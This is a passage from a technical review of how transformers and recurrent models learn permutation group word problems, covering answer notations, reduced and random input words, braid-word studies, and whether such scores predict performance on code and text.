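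PermuFormer's training included a group word problem, because translating a word written in adjacent swaps into one-line notation requires multiplying the swaps together. Kvinge reports that the model learned translation tasks faster than other types of task and reached higher accuracy on them. Composing permutations was harder, especially in RSK notation, which mathematicians would find unnatural for composition.

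### Ways of writing the answer

If the answer is a single token, the model has to find the whole permutation in one pass. If it writes one-line notation object by object, it gets 25 passes for 25 objects, and each pass only has to find one object. It can also use what it has already written, for example to rule out objects it has already placed.

Kvinge's results suggest that extra passes can help. Early versions of PermuFormer struggled with parity, which has a one-token answer. They did better on RSK, which requires more computation but has a longer answer. Kvinge then trained the model to write useful intermediate work before certain answers. For example, before giving the smallest number of adjacent swaps that produces a permutation, the model writes out a shortest sequence of such swaps. Learning improved substantially on the difficult tasks, but the extra passes may not explain the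 whole improvement, because the intermediate work also gives the model more targets to learn from.

An answer can also be a word, but then several answers may be correct. Adjacent swaps 2 and 4 do not affect each other, so the words 4, 2, 1 and 2, 4, 1 have the same product. Kvinge scores exact matches, so the model has to learn which of the correct words to write.

Another option is to ask about only one box, as Wang and colleagues do in some of their tests. Five such answers, one for each box, determine the permutation, so this does not put the problem in an easier complexity class.

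Whether the question asks where an object ends up or which object ends up in a place can still affect how much a model has to store. To find where A ends up in the four-swap example, a model can read from left to right and follow A from place 1 to place 3 and then to place 5, where it stays. If the model is told at the start to find A, it has to store only one number. To find what ends up in place 1, it is easier to work backwards. The object came from place 2, and before that from place 4, so it is D. A model that reads from left to right has to keep track of all five objects, because any of them could end up in place 1. The two conventions for one-line notation, by place and by object, differ in the same way.

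### Codes that always give a valid permutation

One-line notation allows invalid answers, such as 43421, which contains 4 twice. If a model picked each of ten objects independently and at random, it would produce a valid permutation 0.04% of the time. Severo, Karrer and Nolte (2025), in *Learning Distributions over Permutations and Rankings with Factorized Representations*, trained models on three codes that avoid this problem. The table shows DCEBA, which is 43521 in one-line notation, in each code.

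| Code | Entries | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Lehmer code | 3, 2, 2, 1, 0 | Each entry is the number of remaining objects to skip before taking the next one |
| Fisher–Yates draws | 3, 1, 2, 1, 0 | Each entry says how far to the right the object in the current place swaps |
| Insertion vector | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 | Objects 1 to 5 join the row in turn, each with this many objects to its left |

For the Lehmer code, we count the numbers we skip at each step. To take 4, we skip 1, 2 and 3. To take 3 from the remaining 1, 2, 3 and 5, we skip 1 and 2, and so on. The counts add up to 8, the smallest number of adjacent swaps that produces DCEBA. The Fisher–Yates draws are a word in general swaps: (1 4), (2 3), (3 5), (4 5).

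Each entry has its own range, which does not depend on the other entries. Any list within these ranges is a valid permutation, so a model can fill in several entries at once without creating duplicates.

Severo and colleagues tested the effect of notation by training models to generate cyclic permutations of ten objects, which take every object through all ten places when applied repeatedly. They used a fifth of all such permutations for training. With one pass per entry, all notations worked. With fewer passes, models using one-line notation produced invalid answers, while those using the other notations always produced valid ones. Models using Fisher–Yates draws produced only cyclic permutations even in a single pass, because the permutation is cyclic if every draw except the last is greater than zero.

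This advantage probably does not carry over to group words. One-line notation causes trouble when many answers are acceptable and the model chooses each entry independently. A word has only one correct product, so a model that is certain of every entry can write them all at once in any notation. Severo and colleagues' own jigsaw experiment supports this, since each puzzle has one solution and models could find it in a single pass.

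A Lehmer code may even make the running product harder to update. A swap always changes two entries in one-line notation. In a Lehmer code, swapping neighbours changes at most two entries, but swapping distant objects can change many. For example, swapping the first and last of five objects in their original order changes the code from 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 to 4, 1, 1, 1, 0. Severo and colleagues did not test products of words, and Kvinge's mHeight results show no advantage for Lehmer codes over one-line notation in models trained from scratch.

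### Where the answer stands

Most language models use a causal mask, which prevents each position from using information from later ones. *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (Alur, Hays and colleagues, 2025) examines how this affects undoing a permutation. The model is given a permutation and a rearranged list, and must return the original list. For example, given 3 1 2 followed by C A B, it should return A B C.

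They proved that a simplified transformer with a causal mask cannot do this at any depth if the answer has to fit into the positions of the input. In the example, A belongs in the first place of the answer, but the model reads it only after C. Information about A can never reach the position that holds C, however many layers the model has. Every permutation except the identity causes the same problem for at least one item.

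Two layers are sufficient if the causal mask is removed. They are also sufficient with the mask if blank tokens are added after the input, because these positions can use everything before them. In experiments with ten items, the model with a causal mask had a mean squared error of about 2.5, the same as guessing. The error was 0.00015 without the mask and 0.00013 with blank tokens. The proofs concern transformers that have only attention layers, but the restriction on information flow applies to any model with a causal mask.

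A model that writes its answer after the input does not face this limit. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025), a two-layer transformer learned to rearrange 16 tokens according to a permutation in the prompt, writing the result at the end. Experiments on group words usually avoid the limit too, because the model gives the product either after the whole word or after each letter, when it has already read everything it needs. The limit would apply if the prompt listed the starting arrangement first and the experimenter read the final arrangement from those same positions.

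Petschack and colleagues did not publish a comparison between their custom mask and an ordinary causal one, so it is unclear how much the custom mask contributed to their result on S_25.

### Swaps as program code

*Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* turns group words into transcripts of a Python session. Commands rearrange the values of five variables, and occasional print statements show part of the current state. After the four swaps in the example, print(c) would show E. The model learns by predicting the next token, as language models normally do, so only the printed values give it information about the correct state. Printing all five values would make the task too easy, because the model could ignore everything before the last print.

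The researchers first fine-tuned a pretrained transformer, Qwen3-0.6B, on sessions with 64 commands. When each command was a swap, accuracy fell quickly as the gap between prints grew from one command to four. When each command could be any permutation, the model did not learn the task. The choice of tokens can therefore matter for a transformer too, at least in this format.

They then trained models with about 280 million parameters from scratch, using arbitrary permutations. Training progressed from 8 commands with a print after each one to 64 commands with a print after every eighth. The test used 128 commands with a print after every sixteenth. Averaged over five runs, only DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues tracked the state reliably. The transformer had not learned to track the state even in training, so its failure on longer sessions is little evidence about its length generalisation.

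DeltaNet succeeds with the code format even though it does badly when each arbitrary permutation is a single token. The code format probably helps by spreading each permutation over many tokens. A line such as `a, b, c, d, e = c, a, e, b, d` contains about 20 symbols, while any permutation of five objects takes at most four swaps, so the model has plenty of updates to carry them out, much as it does with blank tokens. Only one of its 144 heads consistently used β = 2, which produces an exact swap. Restricting β in that head reduced accuracy considerably, while restricting it in any other head of the same layer had no effect.

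Real programs can also contain steps whose effect is hidden from the model, such as swapping b and c only if a random number is below 0.5. The model then has to store probabilities for the possible arrangements and rescale them whenever a printed value rules some out. A linear update cannot rescale them. Suppose the program repeatedly makes such a random swap and then prints b, which happens to hold its original value each time. c must then hold its original value too, but in the natural linear construction the number representing this falls to 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on. After 20 rounds it is below one in a million, and eventually it is too small for the computer to represent. A non-linear recurrent model could avoid this by rescaling at every step. This is a theoretical argument about two natural ways of storing the probabilities, and the researchers did not test it on trained models.

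## Does it matter whether the input words are reduced?

Reducing the input words does matter, but the effect depends on which of three meanings of "reduced" is used. The length of a minimal-length word gives information about its product, and small groups have no long minimal-length words. Random words avoid both problems, but much of a random word cancels in a small group, and random words don't reach every element of a large group equally often. One study trained the same model on reduced and unreduced words and found a large difference, but much of it may come from how many test inputs also occurred in training.

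### Three meanings of "reduced"

Take the permutation that turns ABCD into DBAC, and let 1, 2 and 3 stand for the adjacent swaps (1 2), (2 3) and (3 4).

| Meaning of "reduced" | A word for DBAC | Length |
|---|---|---|
| As few swaps as possible, between any two places | (1 3), (1 4) | 2 |
| As few adjacent swaps as possible | 1, 3, 2, 1 | 4 |
| Adjacent swaps, with no letter next to a copy of itself | 3, 1, 2, 3, 1, 3 | 6 here, but any even number from 4 up is possible |

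With general swaps, the minimal length is n minus the number of cycles. Here A moves from place 1 to place 3, C from 3 to 4, and D from 4 to 1, which is one cycle. B stays in place, which counts as a second cycle, so the minimal length is 4 − 2 = 2. With adjacent swaps, the minimal length is the number of inversions, which are pairs of objects in the wrong order. D comes before A, B and C, and B comes before A, so the minimal length is 4.

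Petschack and colleagues call a word reduced if no word with fewer swaps equals it. The textbook *An Introduction to Algebraic Combinatorics* (2025) uses the same definition for adjacent swaps, and lists three reduced words for this permutation: 1, 3, 2, 1; 3, 1, 2, 1; and 3, 2, 1, 2. The ShortLex normal form is 1, 3, 2, 1, the first of these in dictionary order. *Can small transformers learn the language of Coxeter groups?* uses "reduced" in the third and weakest sense, that no two neighbouring letters are equal.

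The six-letter word in the table meets the weakest definition but still contains two unnecessary letters. Swaps 3 and 1 involve different places, so their order doesn't matter, and the ending 3, 1, 3 has the same effect as 3, 3, 1, which is just 1. Vernitski (2026), in *There are hard braids*, describes a theorem by Tits that covers all such cases. Three kinds of step are enough to shorten any word in adjacent swaps to minimal length:

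- deleting two equal neighbours
- changing the order of two swaps that share no place
- replacing 1, 2, 1 with 2, 1, 2 or the reverse, and likewise for other neighbouring pairs of swaps.

None of these steps makes the word longer. The last two alone connect any two minimal-length words for the same permutation.

### What a model can read off the word

Besides parity, the length of a minimal-length word shows how far its product is from the identity. In S_5, minimal-length words have five possible lengths with general swaps and eleven with adjacent swaps. If the test permutations are uniformly random, a model that guesses among the permutations with the right minimal length would be right 5/120 = 4.2% of the time with general swaps and 11/120 = 9.2% with adjacent swaps, compared with 0.83% for a blind guess. When the minimal length is ten adjacent swaps, the only possible answer is the complete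 reversal, EDCBA.

One can also infer more about the final arrangement from the letters of a reduced word. In a minimal-length word of general swaps, every place that appears in the word ends up with a different object from the one it started with. In a minimal-length word of adjacent swaps, no two objects change places with each other more than once, so to find their final order a model only has to check whether they ever did. In an unreduced word, they may change places many times, and their final order depends on whether that number is odd or even. Transformers have difficulty generalising this parity computation to longer inputs.

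Minimal-length words in a small group are too short to test long inputs. In S_5, they have at most four swaps if any two elements can be swapped, or ten if only adjacent elements can, so the tests on 512 swaps had to use unreduced words.

Normal forms restrict the input further, because each element has exactly one. The reversal of five objects has 768 minimal-length words in adjacent swaps but only one ShortLex word. A model trained on ShortLex words never has to learn that different words can have the same product. But every new test word then represents an element that never appeared in training as a complete word, so the model cannot succeed by recognising a familiar element spelled differently.

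### Padding with cancelling letters

Padding makes all words the same length, so that length carries no information. Petschack and colleagues describe padding a reduced word with swaps that cancel until it is as long as the longest reduced word in the group. For four objects and adjacent swaps, the longest has six letters, so 1, 3, 2, 1 might become 1, 3, 1, 1, 2, 1. With general swaps, the longest has three letters. The word (1 3), (1 4) has two, and a cancelling pair would make it too long, so it needs a single letter that does nothing, such as (2 2).

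The method of padding affects what a model has to learn. If the cancelling letters are always neighbours, the model can delete equal neighbours and never needs to handle an ending such as 3, 1, 3, where the equal letters are separated. Random words contain both kinds of cancellation. Petschack and colleagues say in a footnote that they generated their training words in general swaps at full length, without reducing them, so these words should contain both kinds too.

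Padded words can also contain information about their original length. In *Learning Topological Invariance*, Halverson and Ruehle (2025) wrote knots as words in crossings between strands. They padded the words to the same length by adding strands with one crossing each, which does not change the knot. Words of equal length could then have different numbers of strands, and a model could use that number to estimate how much padding a word contained.

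### Three data sets for one infinite group

The Coxeter group study compares word types most directly. Its group, Ã_2, is generated by reflections in the three sides of one triangle in a tiling of the plane by equilateral triangles. Each reflection undoes itself, and any two of them, a and b, satisfy aba = bab, as do two adjacent swaps that share a position.

After each letter, the model has to output the descents of the element so far, rather than compute a product. The left descents are the letters that can begin a minimal-length word for the element, and the right descents are those that can end one. For aba, both sets are {a, b}, because bab is the same element. The answer is three yes-or-no decisions, one per reflection.

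The researchers trained a transformer with one attention layer, four heads and about 800,000 parameters on three data sets:

| | Random words | No equal neighbours | ShortLex words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,998 |
| Length | 10 | 10 | Up to 36 |
| Share used for training | 40% | 40% | 30% |
| Accuracy on left descents starts to fall | At letter 5 | At letter 8 | Never |

Letters 5 and 8 are positions within ten-letter words, the length the model had trained on, so its errors there are not a failure to generalise to longer words. On ShortLex words, it found the left descents with 100% accuracy in all four runs and the right descents with 99.96% accuracy on average. The researchers conclude that the quality and consistency of the data affected performance more than anything else.

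The numbers of possible words suggest another explanation for the first two columns. The model answers after every letter, so 800 training words provide 800 examples at each length. There are only 81 possible openings of four random letters, and the training set almost certainly includes them all. But there are 59,049 possible ten-letter words. If the words were drawn uniformly, the expected share of test openings that also occur in training is:

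| Letters read | Random words | No equal neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 5 | 96% | Over 99.9% |
| 6 | 67% | Over 99.9% |
| 7 | 31% | 98% |
| 8 | 11% | 88% |
| 10 | 1% | 41% |

In both data sets, accuracy starts to fall at about the length where unfamiliar openings become common, as one would expect if the model had memorised openings. Words without equal neighbours may have been easier because there are fewer of them. Only 1,536 such words have ten letters, so a set of 2,000 must contain duplicates, and some test words probably also appeared in training.

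Familiar openings were even more common in the ShortLex data. In the main run, only 2% of the test openings were new, all of them longer than 26 letters. But memorisation cannot explain the whole ShortLex result. In a second run, 12.4% of the openings were new, and the model was right on 99.3% of these. In a third, the researchers trained it on all 63 ShortLex words of up to six letters and 136 longer ones, and it was right on all 7,335 new openings in the test.

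The task is easier with ShortLex words. After examining the model's attention patterns, the researchers proved that the first six letters of a ShortLex word determine its left descents. A model that has learned the answers for the 63 words of up to six letters can therefore ignore everything after the sixth letter. Accuracy stayed close to 100% when the researchers hid all but the first five letters, but test accuracy fell below 70% when they hid the first five instead. In a random word, later letters can cancel earlier ones, so no fixed number of opening letters is enough to determine the left descents.

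The right descents of a minimal-length word depend on more of the word. The last letter is always a right descent. The second-to-last letter is also one exactly when some letter, in a position with the same parity as the word's length, matches the letter two places later. For example, abcac has odd length and its third and fifth letters are both c, so it can be rewritten to end in a. The model has to search the whole word for such a match, but it only has to find one and doesn't need to keep a running product.

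The result is therefore good evidence that a normal form can make a particular question about a word much easier, but weak evidence that reduced words would help a model multiply in S_5. Ã_2 is infinite and has 108 elements of length 36, whereas the smallest symmetric group with a 36-letter minimal word in adjacent swaps is S_9, where only the complete reversal has that length. Unlike S_5, Ã_2 is also solvable, since it combines shifts of the plane, which commute, with a copy of S_3.

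A fairer comparison would use the same elements in every data set and hold out the same ones for testing. Depending on the data set, each element would appear as its ShortLex word, a random minimal-length word or a padded word. The number of familiar openings would have to be similar across the data sets.

### How quickly random words spread over a group

Researchers often generate words by drawing letters at random, but a short random word does not give a uniformly random permutation. A single swap of 25 objects, for example, leaves 23 of them in place. In *Limit profile for random transpositions*, Teyssier (2019) studied words made of swaps of n objects, where the two places in each swap are drawn independently, so a letter leaves every object in place with probability 1/n. Diaconis and Shahshahani had shown in 1981 that the product of such a word becomes close to uniformly distributed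 at about ½ n ln n letters, and that the change is abrupt for large n.

The last objects to mix are those that no swap has touched. Each letter names two places, and naming all n at least once takes about ½ n ln n letters because the last few places take a long time to come up. Adjacent swaps mix much more slowly because objects cross the row one place at a time. Lacoin (2013), in *Mixing time and cutoff for the adjacent transposition shuffle*, proved that mixing takes n³ ln n / π² steps when half the steps do nothing, or about half as many real swaps.

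| Objects | Letters needed, general swaps | Real swaps needed, adjacent only |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 10 |
| 10 | 12 | 117 |
| 16 | 22 | 575 |
| 25 | 40 | 2,548 |

Both formulas are for large n, so the numbers for small groups are approximate. They also assume that some letters do nothing, so that a word's length does not determine the parity.

For S_5, the products of even short random words are well mixed. Random words of 32 and 512 letters have almost the same distribution of products, so testing on the longer words increases the computation required without changing which answers are common.

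Random words of the same length can have nearly uniform products in S_10 but far from uniform products in S_25. Teyssier measured the distance from uniform by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of outcomes. After ½ n ln n + cn letters, this distance approaches, as n grows, the distance between Poisson distributions with means 1 + e^(−2c) and 1. These describe the number of objects left in place by the random word and by a uniformly random permutation, respectively. For 24 letters, the formula gives a distance of about 3% with ten objects and 76% with 25.

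In the experiment that trained on ten moving objects and tested on 25, random 24-letter words would therefore give nearly uniform products in training but not in the test. For example, 57% of the test products would be even. With adjacent swaps, 120 letters are roughly enough to mix ten objects but only about a fifth of the number needed to mix 16.

Random words in the larger group also contain less cancellation. Swapping two places in different cycles joins the cycles and increases the distance from the identity by one, while swapping two places in the same cycle splits it and reduces the distance by one. At first nearly all cycles are short, so nearly every swap joins two of them. *A phase transition in the random transposition random walk* (Berestycki and Durrett, 2006) proves that, for large n, the minimal length is close to the number of swaps up to about n/2 swaps and then grows more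 slowly. For 25 objects, n/2 is 12.5, so a random word of up to about 12 swaps is close to minimal length anyway.

A random permutation of ten objects needs 7.1 general swaps on average, so about 17 of the 24 letters in a typical training word are surplus. For a random 24-letter word on 25 objects, the formula in *Limiting behavior of the distance of a random walk* gives a minimal length of about 20, which is probably slightly too high for a group of this size. If the test words were also random, they moved more objects but had far fewer surplus letters, so the larger group was not harder in every respect.

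### Evidence from braid words

Braids are closely related to permutations. A word in adjacent swaps records which neighbouring strands cross, and a braid word also records which strand passes over the other. Repeating a crossing twists the strands further, so only a crossing in the opposite direction cancels it. A braid is trivial if its strands can be completely untangled while their ends stay fixed.

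*Machine learning discovers invariants of braids and flat braids* (Lisitsa, Salles and Vernitski, 2023) compares two ways of writing words with 12 crossings of three strands. One names the places where strands cross, and the other names the strands that cross. Small networks had to decide whether each braid was trivial. Those with one hidden layer reached about 99% precision when the input named strands and 90% when it named places. On ordinary permutation words in S_3, even a network with no hidden layer reached 100% when the input named strands, but only about 50%, which is chance level, when it named places.

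Lisitsa and colleagues arrived at a simple rule for S_3 from the trained weights. Each object has a total, which is the number of swaps involving it at odd positions in the word minus the number at even positions. The product is the identity exactly when all three totals are zero. For example, the word 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2 swaps AB, AC, BC, AB, AC and BC. The total for A is 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0, and the totals for B and C are also zero. The rule fails for four objects, because changing the order of two independent swaps alters the totals but not the product.

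The rule is so simple because most of the computation is done in preparing the input. Labelling each swap with the objects it exchanges requires following those objects through the word, so the high score with strand names is not evidence that the network could have tracked them itself.

For braids, the equivalent rule detects some non-trivial words but not all, and random test words can make it look more reliable than it is. Lisitsa and colleagues applied it to 10,000 random braids at each of several lengths. At 10 crossings, 379 braids passed, of which 262 were trivial. At 50 crossings, 69 passed, of which only five were trivial. Labelling braids trivial if they pass and non-trivial otherwise would be right 98.8% of the time at 10 crossings and 99.4% at 50. Accuracy rises with length because long random braids are almost never trivial, even though the share of "trivial" labels that are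 correct falls from 69% to 7%.

A similar effect could explain a result in *Learning to Unknot*, by Gukov, Halverson and colleagues (2020). They joined the ends of braids to form loops and trained networks to recognise which loops were unknotted. Accuracy increased with the length of the braid word. The networks were also more confident when a standard algebraic measure of the knot was more complex. Long random words may produce knots that are easier to tell from an unknotted loop, in which case the higher accuracy does not mean that the networks process long words better.

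Halverson and Ruehle varied the length of words separately from the number of random moves used to disguise them. They generated many words for each knot by applying 5 to 20 moves that change the word but not the knot, and trained transformers to turn any of these words into a standard one. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of moves increased but showed no clear relation to length between 20 and 50 letters. Models trained on words with five moves lost at most about nine percentage points on words with 10 to 20. In this range, the amount of rewriting needed to simplify a word seems to matter more than its length. By contrast, in *The unknotting number, hard unknot diagrams, and reinforcement learning* (2024), a model that read raw braid words did well with up to 60 crossings but had trouble simplifying larger braids efficiently.

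Petschack and colleagues hope to extend their method to braids, but reduced words are harder to prepare for braids. Tits' theorem has no equivalent for braids with four or more strands. Vernitski found a trivial braid with 16 crossings of four strands that the corresponding simplifying steps cannot untangle unless the word first gets longer. More powerful steps can untangle it, but no fixed limit on the number of strands per step is enough for every braid. In one example with 64 crossings of eight strands, steps that involve up to four neighbouring strands only change the order of independent crossings. A program that simplifies random braid words with small local steps can therefore leave a trivial braid looking complicated, which cannot happen with permutations written in adjacent swaps.

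## Do scores on group words predict performance on code and text?

Scores on group words only partly predict performance on code and text. Tracking chess moves, program variables or possessions in a story is, in the general case, at least as hard as multiplying in S_5. But architectures that differ greatly in how well they learn group words can score almost the same on code, and the one model tested on both S_5 and ordinary programs failed on the two tasks for different reasons. Group word scores are better at predicting performance on long inputs in which most steps affect the answer. Each relevant study compares only a few models, so none measures how strongly the two kinds of score correlate.

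### Swaps as programs, stories and chess moves

A reduction translates every instance of one problem into an instance of another, so that solving the second also solves the first. Merrill and colleagues sketch reductions from S_5 to Python programs and to stories, in which it is enough to follow one marked object. The table translates the word (1 3), (3 5), (1 2). In the program, the variable c starts at 1 and the others start at 0. In the story, Alice, Bob, Carl, Dan and Emma each have a coin, and every coin except Carl's is a dime.

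| Swap | Program | Story | a, b, c, d, e afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | | | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| (1 3) | `a, c = c, a` | Alice and Carl trade coins | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| (3 5) | `c, e = e, c` | Carl and Emma trade coins | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| (1 2) | `a, b = b, a` | Alice and Bob trade coins | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 |

Bob ends up with the odd coin, so the word moves the object in place 3 to place 2. Repeating this with the 1 starting in each of the other variables would give the rest of the product. The translation turns each swap into one line regardless of the other swaps, so it does none of the multiplication.

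Merrill and colleagues give a full proof for chess. A black rook stands on a8 and black queens on b8, c8, d8 and e8. To exchange the pieces on a8 and c8, Black plays a8–a7, c8–c6, a7–c7, c6–a6, c7–c8 and a6–a8, while White moves a piece back and forth between a1 and b1. The same moves work whichever of these pieces are on the two squares, because a queen can make any move a rook can. After the whole word, the rook is on a8 exactly when object 1 is back where it started.

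The proof needs a notation that gives only the starting and target squares. Standard chess notation also names the piece, so a model could find the rook by looking for the last move that begins with R. The proof also ignores the rule that repeated positions lead to a draw. At 12 moves per swap, a word of 100 swaps takes 1,200 moves, far more than a normal game.

The wording of a story also affects how hard it is to track who owns what. If every sentence named the coin, as "Carl gives Alice the quarter" does, the last mention of the quarter would be enough to identify its owner. Merrill and colleagues note that the coin-trading story is NC1-complete, but that the format of an earlier entity-tracking test by Kim and Schuster is not.

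### What a reduction proves

A model that can evaluate every program of this kind can also compute the product of every word in S_5. So if TC0 and NC1 differ, no fixed-depth transformer with logarithmic precision can evaluate all such programs in a single pass. This worst-case result does not show that the programs people write contain long chains of swaps, or that a model needs to follow such chains to predict ordinary text.

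Li and colleagues emphasise the opposite direction, that any other state-tracking task in NC1 can be converted into permutation tracking because the word problem for S_5 is NC1-complete. They consider this a good reason to study permutations. But the conversion, which relies on Barrington's construction, can be long and artificial, and a network trained on swaps has not learned to carry it out. Whether skill at one task carries over to another therefore has to be tested.

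### One model on real programs and on S_5

Rahmani (2026), in *Debugging code world models*, tested the same model on both code and group words. A code world model is a language model trained to simulate a program by writing out each line as it runs, followed by the values of the variables. On CruxEval, a benchmark of short Python functions, the model predicted 85.0% of 800 outputs correctly. On programs from HumanEval, another coding benchmark, it got 91.4% right. On group words written as S_5 programs, in which every line rearranges five variables, its accuracy collapsed beyond 64 lines.

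Excluding programs that exceeded the token limit, 73% of the failures on CruxEval involved text strings, although only 46% of the outputs were strings. Rahmani attributes this to tokenisation, because the same characters can become different tokens depending on their neighbours. In a controlled test with five nested functions, the model solved all 70 problems without strings but only 25% of those with strings. Tests on group words with one token per swap would not detect this weakness.

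On S_5, the model usually went wrong by miscopying the next line of the program. When Rahmani supplied the correct line at each step, the model was still right 90% of the time after 128 lines, or about one error in 1,200 lines if errors are independent. Transformers that write out running products seem to have a similar problem, losing track of which letter comes next. Long real programs could cause the same problem, but only 0.8% of the CruxEval programs and 4.1% of the HumanEval programs exceeded the limit of about 8,000 tokens.

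### Language models without special training

The developers of StateBench, the benchmark with up to 64,000 variable assignments, also tested language models that had not trained on it. Two of these models have seven billion parameters each and similar training data. One, Olmo 3, is a transformer. The other, from *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026), uses Gated DeltaNet in three-quarters of its layers and attention in the rest.

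Both models did well when variables always kept their starting values. When variables could take new values, accuracy was about 90%. On the hardest class, which includes swaps, both models scored at chance at every length. These are the best scores from six ways of wording each problem, so they overstate typical accuracy.

Limited expressivity cannot explain the hybrid's failure, because its recurrent layers allow negative eigenvalues and small models with such layers learned this class when trained on it. The larger hybrid evidently did not learn it from ordinary pretraining, at least not in a way that these prompts could elicit.

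The wording of the task had a large effect on scores. Copying c into a can appear as `a <- c`, as "Copy the current contents of cell C1 into cell A1", or as a statement about "magic numbers" hidden in an unrelated essay. On the easiest class, small models given the same underlying assignments were nearly perfect with the magic numbers and close to chance with the spreadsheet. A score in one format is therefore weak evidence about the same task in another format, and even weaker evidence about code or text in general.

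Four commercial models did much better but also had difficulty with long inputs. In *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna performed strongly on the two easier classes, but on the two harder ones they fell to chance when inputs reached between about 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. Chance was near zero because the models had to write the final state instead of choosing from five options.

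The developers do not report how much reasoning these models could do or whether they could run code, and either setting could change the result. At roughly 15 to 25 tokens per assignment, the failures occur between 400 and 4,000 assignments. Writing ten tokens after each assignment would take 4,000 to 40,000 tokens, more than a low reasoning limit allows. A model with a Python interpreter could run the assignments as code. The scores therefore show that these models fail under one unspecified set of conditions, but do not show that they cannot track state over long inputs.

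The models failed on both the solvable class and the general one, so solvability does not explain which classes they failed on. In both, unlike in the two easier classes, many updates depend on earlier values. A test on long sums modulo some number might have predicted the failure just as well as a test on S_5.

### Does ordinary code resemble a group word?

To find out how often real programs need this kind of tracking, StateBench applies its sensitivity measure, the share of steps at which a change could affect the result, to CruxEval programs. It follows the path each function takes on its given input and unrolls the loops. The programs cluster at very low and very high sensitivity, with a smoother spread in between. Because high sensitivity is typical of StateBench's harder classes, the paper concludes that the harder kinds of tracking matter for natural code.

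High sensitivity is only limited evidence that a program uses group-like updates. A function that builds a word by appending one letter at a time is highly sensitive, because changing any intermediate value changes the output, but a model can find the output by copying the letters in order. The theory that links high sensitivity to group-like updates describes how sensitivity grows with input length, so we cannot use it to classify a single short program. Sensitivity also differs little between the solvable class and the general one. The CruxEval result shows that many real programs depend on most of their intermediate values, but not that they contain anything like S_5.

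### Better at swaps, but not much better at code

Merrill, Li and colleagues compared transformers and hybrids on synthetic and real code. For the synthetic test, they trained models on programs that repeatedly rearrange five variables. For real code, they compared the benchmark scores of the seven-billion-parameter models at successive stages of training.

| Test | Transformer | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
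| Synthetic swaps, up to 128 updates | Accuracy falls quickly with length | Near-perfect throughout |
| Code benchmarks, after pretraining | 19.6 | 17.1 |
| Code benchmarks, after further training on selected data | 32.1 | 32.9 |
| Code benchmarks, after training on long texts | 30.9 | 32.4 |

The hybrid has a clear advantage on swaps but at most a small one on code. It still learned more efficiently in general, matching the transformer's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with 49% fewer training tokens.

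The ability to track swaps may not be the reason. Removing negative eigenvalues cut the hybrid's accuracy on 128 synthetic updates to 36%, compared with 20% for guessing among five values. Yet Merrill, Li and colleagues found that removing them made very little difference to how efficiently Gated DeltaNet models learned ordinary text. They describe this as "in potential disagreement with theory", though they add that the restricted version might be more expressive than transformers in other ways.

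The theory treats language modelling as a collection of many small tasks, some much more common than others. If an architecture can express a task compactly, it may need fewer examples to learn it, and so less data to reach a given overall loss. Expressivity could therefore help even on benchmarks that contain no swaps. But this assumes that ordinary text contains enough tasks that one architecture can express and the other cannot, and the experiments do not identify any such tasks.

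### Which words does a hybrid predict better?

Li and Merrill (2026), in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, examined which words account for the hybrid's advantage. They gave the two seven-billion-parameter models the same text and compared the log-probabilities they assigned to each correct next token. The hybrid's average advantage was 0.0384 on content words, such as nouns and verbs, and 0.0238 on function words, such as "the" and "of", or about 3.9% and 2.4% more probability for the correct token. The advantage almost disappeared when the next token completed a long sequence that had already appeared in the text, as one would expect if attention is enough for copying.

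The hybrid's advantage was larger on opening brackets than on closing ones in prose, code and markup. An opening bracket begins something new, whereas the earlier text largely determines which closing bracket is needed.

Li and Merrill also tested entity tracking directly. They described two people with different attributes, inserted up to 1,024 tokens of filler, and asked the model which person had a given attribute. The hybrid did better, but the attributes never change in this test, so it measures whether a model can remember a fact rather than whether it can combine a sequence of updates.

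The same patterns appeared in a pair of older NVIDIA models, one of them a hybrid with Mamba-2 layers. Mamba can only express computations in TC0. If TC0 and NC1 differ, a hybrid of this kind cannot solve the S_5 word problem at every length, so its advantage on content words must come from something other than that ability. The two models also differ in other parts of their design, so recurrence may not fully explain the advantage.

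Li and Merrill suggest that recurrent layers help a model keep track of what a document is about. For example, if a book changes hands several times in a story and ends up with Mary, words about reading become more likely when the story returns to her. They argue that A_5 captures only part of this, because it rearranges a fixed set of five objects. Text and code can introduce new people, objects and variables at any point, along with relations such as who owns what. Permuting more objects would enlarge the state, but would not add relations or let new objects appear midway. Li and Merrill call this explanation speculative. Their statistical model, which includes the type of word, its frequency and whether it repeats earlier text, explains only about 0.2% of how much the gap varies from token to token.

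### A needed skill, or the wrong kind of tracking?

The case for testing models on group words is that they isolate a skill that general-purpose models need. Ebrahimi and colleagues point out that a chess move, a variable assignment and a swap of two entities are all updates that a model must apply in order. A model that cannot combine such updates reliably cannot reliably evaluate a program that depends on them, even if it knows Python syntax. Ordinary benchmarks can hide this weakness, because a model may recognise a familiar program or guess the result from its variable names.

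The StateBench developers propose instead that easier kinds of state tracking may be more common in practice and may already explain the differences between architectures. In their experiments, transformers trained on StateBench failed on longer problems even in the easiest class, where recurrent models succeeded. Recurrent models could therefore have a practical advantage even on tasks that don't require solving S_5 word problems. The developers leave open how much the harder classes contribute to differences in practice.

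*Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* notes that better architectures for synthetic state tracking have brought only modest gains in language-model evaluations. It suggests that real code poses a different problem, because a model often cannot see or compute every update exactly. For example, the model may skip the steps of a loop that takes a lot of compute, or have to infer an input from an output that several inputs could have produced. Group word problems do not include this uncertainty.

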